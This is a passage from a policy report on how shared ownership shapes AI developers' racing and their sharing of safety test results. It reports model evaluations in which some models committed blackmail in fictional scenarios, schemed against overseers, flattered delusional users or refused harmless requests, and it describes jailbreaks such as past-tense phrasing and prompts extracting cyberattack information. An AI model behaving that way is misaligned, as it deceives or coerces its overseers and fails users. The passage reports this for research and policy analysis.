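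In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (en)

and teams take full precautions if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% if neither has a stake in the other. It falls to 71% if each gives the other's profit a weight of 0.137, and to 50% with a weight of 0.5. At 0.75 the danger disappears. Alphabet's one-way stake in Anthropic would have a smaller effect than the first of these.

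### How large a stake would change the decision

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how a developer might decide whether to hurry. Two careful developers each win half the time, and the winner's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If one of them hurries while the other stays careful, it wins 70% of the time, but its model then has a 20% chance of disaster. The developer's expected payoffs are:

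- Staying careful: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95κ = 0.475 + 0.475κ
- Hurrying: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95κ = 0.56 + 0.285κ

A developer does better by taking care than by hurrying only if κ, the weight it puts on its rival's payoff, is at least 0.085 / 0.19, or about 0.45. A developer with a silent stake of 13.7% in its rival gets 0.54 from care and 0.60 from hurrying, so it hurries. An owner that controls both developers and holds equal shares in them gets 0.95 if both are careful and 0.845 if it lets one hurry, so it keeps both careful. Microsoft's weight on OpenAI and Amazon's on Anthropic are both below 0.25, which is also too low to make care the better choice.

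If neither developer has a stake in the other, both hurry. Each then wins half the time with a 20% chance of disaster, for a payoff of 0.40, whereas each would get 0.475 if both were careful. Stopping a race is also harder than avoiding one. When the other developer is already hurrying, a developer does better by being careful only if κ is at least 0.72. When κ is between 0.45 and 0.72, a developer will be careful if it expects the other to be, and will hurry if it doesn't.

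The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous hurrying is. If hurrying had more than a 32% chance of causing disaster, a developer with no stake would stay careful for its own sake. If the chance were below about 28%, a developer with a 13.7% stake would still hurry. In this example, a stake like Alphabet's changes the decision only when the chance is between about 28% and 32%.

### When developers can adjust their speed

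A real developer can slow down a little, so a small stake may have a small effect instead of none. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of new models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how much to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value.

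Gan assumes that at full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule that maximises the three developers' combined value would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. A single owner of all three would choose the pace set by this rule.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, developers accept another month of delay if it lowers this hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing developer requires a reduction of at least 0.083, because it ignores the other two developers' losses and delaying would reduce its own chance of winning the prize.

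Gan does not consider partial ownership, but a profit weight fits easily into the same condition. If every developer gives each rival's profit a weight of κ, the required reduction becomes

(0.0075 + 0.075 × (1 − κ)) / (1 + 2κ)

The numerator shrinks because a prize taken from a rival is worth less, and the denominator grows because the developer counts part of the others' losses. With κ = 0.137, the result is 0.057. Judging by the risks that Gan reports for similar values, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 58%. This is a large effect for a small stake, but it requires each of the three developers to hold stakes in both of the others. If only one of them held 13.7% of one other, as Alphabet does, the risk would fall to roughly 72%.

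Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as forecasts. When the assumed risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, which leaves much less risk for shared ownership to remove.

### The number of competitors

Common control also reduces the number of independent competitors. In most race models, this makes a disaster less likely. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

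In their model, firms race when there are enough of them, even though they expect building the technology to leave them worse off. A firm that drops out would still suffer if a disaster happened, so it may as well try to win. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained this logic and suggested limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. Giving each firm more resources can make a disaster less likely when there are few firms, but more likely when there are many.

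Adding competitors does not always raise the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors found that it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when μ = 5. Only weak teams cut safety in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. In Polborn's *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. If that is right, a merger that left two developers instead of five would increase the danger.

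A single owner of the whole industry would still accept some risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep improving a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Competing firms never stop before the point where a monopolist would, and they may go well beyond it. But the monopolist stops only when the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to its own business.

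### What developers know about each other

Leaks through a shared investor can affect safety as well as research. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, with two teams, no stakes and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

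When capabilities are public, the stronger team can work out how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. If its lead in capability is Δ, it lowers its safety to Δ/e, because at any higher level the weaker team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. A close race is therefore very dangerous, since a small lead leaves the stronger team with little safety.

Suppose that a shared owner gives each team a weight of 0.137 on the other's profit but also lets each learn the other's capability. In the same example, the risk rises from 33% to 37%, because the leak adds more risk than the shared ownership removes. The weight would have to be about 0.24 to cancel the effect of the leak. But when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is safer than either.

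Information is more helpful when developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while knowledge of how to keep AI safe improves steadily. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, and the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

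The two results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety once and cannot respond to each other. That assumption seems less realistic for developers that release new models every few months. A shared owner's knowledge would therefore do the most good if it let each developer confirm that the other had not secretly sped up, and the most harm if the leader learned from it how little care it could take and still win.

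### When competition increases care

Competition can also push developers to spend more on safety, since customers prefer products that do not embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that build products on one supplier's language model. The companies bear the cost when the model gives bad advice or produces offensive text, and each can pay for further safety training. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Competing companies therefore generally spend more on safety than a common owner would want, since that owner would want to maximise their combined profit.

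Tsoy's formulas imply that two competing companies would use about 29% more safety data than a common owner of both would. This assumes that their products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and that the supplier's own contribution is small. The supplier may spend too little, because its customers do not pay it for the whole benefit. Someone who owned both the supplier and its customers would count that benefit in full.

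In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe another case where rivalry slows developers down. Two firms each decide whether to release a new system immediately or test it privately first. If being first brings a large advantage, both may release too early. But if private tests are unreliable and the two systems have similar flaws, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. Joint ownership could then speed up release, because the owner would benefit from what both releases revealed.

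Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and the race models mostly leave out customers. Together they suggest that shared ownership could reduce spending on the everyday safety that buyers notice while making developers more careful about disasters that would ruin them all.

### An experiment on racing

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants race each other over at least five rounds. After the fifth, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

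The two researchers had predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. A later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions found that the opponent's choices mattered more. Other things being equal, the odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

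This fits the idea that competitive pressure leads to risk-taking, but it is weak evidence about shared ownership. Nobody received a share of an opponent's winnings, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. A stake in the opponent would also have changed the incentives little. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same race, switching from Safe to Unsafe adds 1.4 to a player's earnings in that round and takes 0.4 from the opponent's. Even a player who valued the opponent's money as much as their own would gain 1.0 from the switch, before counting the risk of a setback. A better test would give players shares in each other's winnings and make both lose everything in a disaster.

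### Exchanging shares to reduce racing

If owning stakes in rivals makes AI developers more careful, developers could exchange shares for that purpose. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested in 2022 that a leading AI company might reduce the pressure to race by making deals with its competitors. These could include mergers, agreements to share information, and letting competitors hold equity in the leader so that they have a reason to cooperate.

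The exchange would have to be very large. If two companies each bought the same fraction of the other, the profit weight would equal that fraction, so the earlier example would require stakes of about 45%. At Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, a 45% stake would be worth about $570 billion. OpenAI's reported valuation is similar, so the two could in principle swap shares without using much cash. Alternatively, the shareholders of each company could swap 31% of their shares with the other group. Each group would then own 69% of its original company and 31% of the other, which gives a weight of 0.31 / 0.69 = 0.45 if managers continued to serve their original owners.

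Customers would pay for this extra care. In the earlier two-firm market, a mutual weight of 0.45 raises the price by about 26%, so competition authorities would probably object to such a swap.

The closest formal study, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), adds to Armstrong's model a pledge that the winner will give part of any extremely large profits to charity. Winning then brings a company less, and losing is less bad if the company values the causes that receive the money. A pledge of 45% would have the same effect on racing as a profit weight of 0.45 if companies valued the donations as highly as their own profits. If they valued the donations half as much, the pledge would have to be about 62%. Bova and colleagues found that companies had more reason to make the pledge when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw after learning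 who was ahead.

Shares and pledges affect only financial motives. Some founders believe a competitor would misuse very powerful AI, and others may simply want to be first. A share of the competitor's profits does little to change either motive.

### Outside rivals and harm to the public

The most obvious limit on an owner's influence is that other developers keep racing. When one of Gan's three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. In Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor alone determines whether a given level of risk can last. If an owner holds two careful developers, its restraint could therefore mainly help a third developer. Agreements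 with outsiders might solve this problem, but they also raise legal questions.

A shared owner also would not bear most of the harm from a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, which gives companies too little reason to prevent them. Much of AI's benefit also goes to customers, who often get more from a product than they pay for it. Choi and his co-authors show that a single developer's interests match society's only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. Suppose that a model would earn $10 billion in profit and give customers another $20 billion in benefits, and that a disaster would cost $90 billion. The developer would get a third of the total benefit, so its incentives match society's if it would have to pay a third of the disaster's cost, or $30 billion. If it had to pay only $10 billion, it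 would release the model too early.

Limited liability further reduces the owner's share of the cost. Shareholders can generally lose what they invested in a company but don't have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $3 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $30 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, so a precaution that cost $15 billion and removed the danger would not be worth it to them.

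Common ownership does not necessarily give owners more reason to take the precaution. If the same people also own a second developer, a separate company worth $1 trillion that the accident would not harm, they still stand to lose only the first. If they merged the two, victims could claim against the whole $2 trillion. The expected loss would rise to $20 billion, and the precaution would be worth its cost. An owner that keeps its developers in separate companies can therefore have less reason to be careful than one that combines them.

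In the race models, a disaster ruins every developer, so the cap on liability has less effect. The cap matters most for accidents that badly harm the public but leave most of the owner's wealth intact. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race can stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and derives the minimum liability this would require. A shared owner might make developers more sensitive to that liability but cannot replace it.

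### Nuclear plants and carbon emissions

Other hazardous industries provide some evidence on how owners treat safety. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to independent power companies, and a few large buyers came to own many of them. In the 2014 paper *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and some measures improved, although some people had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

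An owner of many reactors has reason to be careful, since a serious accident at one could lead regulators to close others. But the sales also removed price regulation, and a reactor that shuts down because of a fault earns nothing in a competitive market. Hausman's comparison does not separate the incentive to avoid shutdowns from the effect of having several reactors under one owner. Nuclear operators also work under close government inspection and don't race to finish first. The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, requires every reactor's operator to contribute if the damages from an accident at any reactor exceed its insurance, although it also caps the total. AI developers have no comparable scheme. The study is good evidence that profit-seeking owners of several hazardous sites can maintain safety under strict rules, but it provides little evidence about what they would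 do without those rules.

Carbon emissions are a closer test of whether diversified shareholders care about harm to others. Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that a fund with shares in the whole economy should want oil companies to pollute less, even if that lowers their profits. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every company, and an oil company could give up $1 billion in profit to spare the others $5 billion in climate damage. The fund would lose $50 million on its shares in the oil company but avoid $250 million in losses on its other shares.

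José Azar and three co-authors found in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021) that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street concentrated their engagement on large polluters in which they held significant stakes. Companies in which the three had larger holdings also tended to have lower emissions afterwards. The funds may have influenced the companies, but companies already becoming cleaner may also have attracted more investment, and governments and customers were pressing for cuts at the same time.

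Condon's reasoning applies to AI more strongly than the race models suggest. An index fund with small stakes in several developers would also own shares in banks, hospitals and factories that an AI disaster could damage, so it would take into account losses that an investor in developers alone would ignore. But it would consider only lost profits, and its small stake in each developer would give it few votes.

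## Sharing and withholding of safety test results

When developers test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, their findings would often help other developers. A trick that gets one chatbot to explain how to build a weapon may well work on another. Ownership affects who hears about these findings, because a company with a stake in a rival loses money when the rival's reputation suffers.

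### Who gains from telling whom

Suppose a tester at one AI developer finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of a competitor's model. The tester's company can keep quiet, tell the competitor privately or publish the finding. The following figures are invented:

- If the company keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance of an accident. It would cost the competitor $500 million and the tester's company $50 million, because an accident makes customers and regulators wary of all AI.
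- Writing up the finding and helping with the repair costs the tester's company $8 million. The competitor fixes the flaw whether it hears privately or reads about it in the press.
- Publication also costs the competitor $100 million in profit as customers leave, and $30 million of that goes to the tester's company.

Telling the competitor privately saves the tester's company $5 million in expected losses and costs it $8 million. If the company gives the competitor's profit a weight of κ, it also counts a gain of κ × $50 million from helping the competitor avoid an accident. Publishing has the same effects, plus a gain of $30 million and a loss of κ × $100 million. The table compares both choices with keeping quiet.

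| Arrangement | Profit weight | Tell the competitor privately | Publish | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rivals | 0 | −$3 million | +$27 million | Publish |
| Silent stake of 13.7% | 0.137 | +$4 million | +$20 million | Publish |
| One owner controlling both, with equal shares | 1 | +$47 million | −$23 million | Tell privately |

A private warning is better than silence once the weight reaches 0.06. Publishing is better than a private warning until the weight reaches 0.30, the fraction of the competitor's lost profit that the tester's company gains. If the tester's company gained only $10 million from the departing customers, that threshold would fall to 0.10. In that case, a company with no stake would still publish, but one with a 13.7% stake would be better off warning its competitor privately.

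A developer that finds a serious flaw in a competitor's model can warn the competitor privately or publish the finding. The competitor repairs the flaw in either case, so a private warning is not necessarily bad for safety. But after a private warning, customers don't learn that the model had a serious flaw, and outside researchers can't check the repair. Publication is also risky because criminals may use the flaw before the competitor fixes it.

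A stake like Alphabet's in Anthropic can discourage disclosure only by the investor. It gives Google a reason to play down flaws in Claude, but gives Anthropic no reason to do the same for Gemini. Amazon has an additional reason to keep quiet about Claude's flaws, because it earns fees when its cloud customers use the model.

Developers owned by the same parent company have stronger reasons to share safety test results with each other than independent developers do. Thorough testing requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, so the parent saves money if one developer can use the other's results. A fix for one developer's model may also work on the other's, especially if both models were trained on the same data. The public may also blame the whole group for an accident at one developer.

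The same similarities discourage the group from publishing, because if a safeguard fails in one model, journalists and regulators will probably try the same attack on the others. This risk can also deter separate rivals from publishing. In the example, if publication had a 50% chance of exposing the same flaw in the tester's own model, at a cost of $60 million, the expected loss would cancel the $30 million gained from the competitor's customers.

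A rival with no stake in a developer has a motive to publicise flaws in that developer's models. This is useful to customers but makes the rival's claims less trustworthy, since it may exaggerate a small problem or choose a test on which its own model does well. Bad news from an investor in the developer is more believable, because the investor loses money if others believe it.

### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

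In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Neither owned any part of the other. Each ran tests it had built for its own models, and both published their results on 27 August.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which they also ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For most of the work, a version of Claude played the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude then scored the results, generally without being told which model had produced them, and the researchers read some of the conversations.

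They found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned, but all of them did worrying things in some scenarios. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests when the instructions at the start of the conversation encouraged it. Both models gave recipes for improvised bombs and advice on attacking sporting events, usually in response to a simple request. Opus 4 did some of the same but resisted more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional.

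Overall, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. It was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, though only in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In separate fictional scenarios that give a model a motive for blackmail, o3 committed it 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. The researchers had to modify those scenarios for the two models, so the figures are not comparable with those for Claude.

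OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed an operator's instructions very well when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly better than o3. They refused to answer difficult factual questions up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more. Claude was more easily fooled than o3 by harmful requests phrased in the past tense, such as which tactics for promoting racism had worked historically. In tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

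Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the interfaces they sell to outside programmers, and each switched off some of its external safety filters for the other. This gave them more freedom than an ordinary customer but much less than an employee. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI published long passages of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with that model's interface.

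Anthropic and OpenAI each reported results that favored the other, although separate rivals have an incentive to stress each other's faults. Anthropic reported that o3 matched or beat its own models. OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following instructions, and that Claude's lower scores on OpenAI's main test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) came mostly from errors in the automatic grading.

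Reciprocity probably explains much of this restraint. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. The commercial stakes were also low, because the models had been on sale for some time and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can assess each other fairly when each expects a report on its own models, but it didn't test whether they would disclose a serious flaw in an unreleased model.

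Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination between developers takes a lot of organising, and they expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers. Common ownership could reduce the organising, since a shared parent company can give both laboratories the same tools and full access to each other's models.

### What a second tester adds

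Common tools and full access can also make a second test less useful. The 2025 exercise shows how closely a company's tests fit its own models. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses. OpenAI's staff had found many of their most effective prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, then used them unchanged on Claude. Claude may therefore have had weaknesses that those prompts could not reveal.

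Some of the problems came from OpenAI's automatic grader, which recognised blunt refusals but often misclassified polite redirections. In one case, a user asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors were more common for Claude than for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI noticed them only because people checked the results by hand.

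Anthropic had a similar problem because it had built its main testing setup for Claude. The setup passed instructions for using software tools as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism, which almost certainly caused the clear tool-use mistakes that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of all conversations. Most of Claude's large apparent lead in sabotaging tasks without a monitor noticing also came from how the setup handled the OpenAI models' reasoning.

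A company that tests only its own models might never notice that its tests have such limits. Two laboratories with the same tests, training data and code would tend to miss the same flaws, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two testing teams misses a fraction m of serious flaws, and that ρ measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 for independent teams to 1 for teams that miss exactly the same flaws. The fraction that both miss is

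m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two teams each miss 20% of flaws, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent and 12% when their misses are half correlated (ρ = 0.5). If they miss exactly the same flaws, they still miss 20% together, so the second team adds nothing. Shared code or data can also put the same flaw into both models, so that one missed flaw causes harm through two products.

Pooling can also spoil a test directly, as old Cursor code did when it got into Grok 4.5's training data.

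A parent company can preserve an independent second opinion on safety if it keeps two testing teams separate and lets each develop its own methods. But it pays for both teams and bears only part of the harm that the second might prevent, so it will be tempted to merge them.

Even a separate team is not fully independent if the same owner controls its budget and its managers' careers. The team may report honestly to the parent company but have no power to tell anyone else. By contrast, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, neither could withdraw the other's report.

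### The Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft was already a major investor in OpenAI when the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. In a 2023 document for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Staff from both companies documented a model's risks in detail, including the results of attacks by their own testers. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. It listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint process.

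The board did not review GPT-4 before its first use by the public. In late 2022, Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

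Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though approval came later. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the incident under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). A New Yorker investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI's advice is less certain than the test itself, which Microsoft has admitted.

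Microsoft's stake gave it a reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, but evidently not a strong enough one. Microsoft would get the whole benefit of a better search engine but bear only part of any damage to OpenAI. It also already had the model, so it could break the rule requiring the board's approval.

The test did not become public until June 2024, well over a year later. Neither company had much reason to reveal it, since it embarrassed both. OpenAI's employees could have revealed it, but many owned shares, and the company's standard departure papers barred them from criticising it or they would lose those shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's shares on these grounds and would drop the clause.

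A joint board can also fail because of the developer's actions. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same lawsuit that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting...* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

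### Amazon's warning about Anthropic's models

Amazon part-owns Anthropic and also has its own competing models. In June 2026, Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills. Nellis reported for Reuters in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US governments crackdown* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with senior US officials that week. The report relied on one unnamed person.

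Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* compiles more detail from other outlets. According to Politico, Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model, and Amazon raised this with officials on Thursday 11 June. The next day the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting both down worldwide.

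Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow. It said the method had uncovered only minor security holes, which other publicly available models could also find, and that no tester had found a way to defeat its safeguards broadly. Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic got. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, while a source close to the company's position told Fortune that it had suddenly been given 90 minutes.

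Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the conversations. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks. Politico's source said that officials had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. If so, Amazon did not initiate the conversations, and its behaviour would be easier to explain, since a company that sells cloud services to the government would be unwise to hide a security flaw when officials ask about one.

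If the reports are right, Amazon disclosed the flaw despite its large stake in Anthropic. At November's share price, each 1% fall in Anthropic's value costs Amazon about $3.4 billion, counting its convertible notes. But Amazon also trains models that compete with Claude, and a shutdown of Anthropic's best model could help them. We can't tell from this case which of these interests mattered, or whether Amazon simply thought the flaw was dangerous.

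The simple example also leaves out the audience Amazon chose, which was the government. Telling the government privately avoids a public scandal but informs a body that can force the developer to act, which can be worse for the developer than publication.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Most sharing of test results between large AI developers now goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, by March 2025 all members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange certain information about risks to public safety and national security.

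The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists nine permitted uses. For example, a member may use what it receives to improve its safety tests or to train its own model to resist an attack. It may not use the information for ordinary product development. A company therefore loses less by sharing, because a competitor should gain only in safety.

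Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped pass on private warnings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about them. Such warnings let competitors fix their models without keeping the flaws from the public.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum has not said how many flaws there were or how long they took to fix, so outsiders cannot verify how well the system works. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, notes that the full agreement is not public either, which leaves its enforcement unclear. The comment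 also suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers share sensitive work with other laboratories even when they would not allow its publication.

Some members of the Forum hold stakes in others. These stakes may make sharing easier, since Google loses less by helping Anthropic than by helping a developer it holds no stake in. But they don't seem to be necessary, because Meta takes part without such a stake. They also aren't sufficient, since SpaceX was not a member as of May 2026 despite Alphabet's stake in it. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers that aren't members.

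The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will withhold information if they fear that sharing it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore recommends that taking part in an information exchange should not by itself trigger a duty to report to the authorities, and that companies should handle near misses through voluntary channels. There is a good argument for this, because a company that expects punishment for every near miss will stop recording them. But the recommendation also means that six companies, several of which have invested in one another, could all know about a weakness that regulators and customers do not.

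### What developers have to disclose by law

California and the European Union require AI developers to disclose some safety information, regardless of who owns the developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

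These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

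The revenue of a developer's affiliates counts towards the $500 million. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controller. Suppose a laboratory has trained a large enough model but earns only $20 million a year. Alphabet's revenue would make the laboratory a large developer if Alphabet owned all of it, but almost certainly wouldn't count if Alphabet held only a non-voting 13.7% stake. The laboratory would then escape the heavier duties, even though Alphabet would have a financial interest in its reputation. The rule makes no practical difference to Anthropic or OpenAI, which each earn far more than $500 million on their own.

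Under SB 53, control matters only for this threshold. The law does not require a developer to share its safety test results with a sister company, and two laboratories with the same parent each report on their own models.

Under SB 53, all developers of such models, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. These incidents include injury after someone steals a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that a tester discovers before anyone is harmed would usually not qualify. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, which would help someone in Kokotajlo's position.

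The EU's duties start at a lower level of computing power, but more of the information goes to regulators than to the public. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The threshold depends on the model, not revenue, so there is no need to count affiliates.

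Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each model before release, and report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. A laboratory with the same parent company would have difficulty qualifying as independent.

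The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them. A start-up with no ties to the developer is entitled to this information on the same terms as an investor. The information covers what the start-up needs to use the model properly, which may be much less than a partner with a seat on a joint safety board sees.

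Neither California's rules nor the EU's duties on general-purpose models require a developer to report a flaw it finds in another company's model. A rival may publish the flaw, an investor may keep it secret, and a parent company may share it only among its own laboratories, unless the flaw leads to an incident that one of them has to report.

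## How competition law reviews stakes in AI developers

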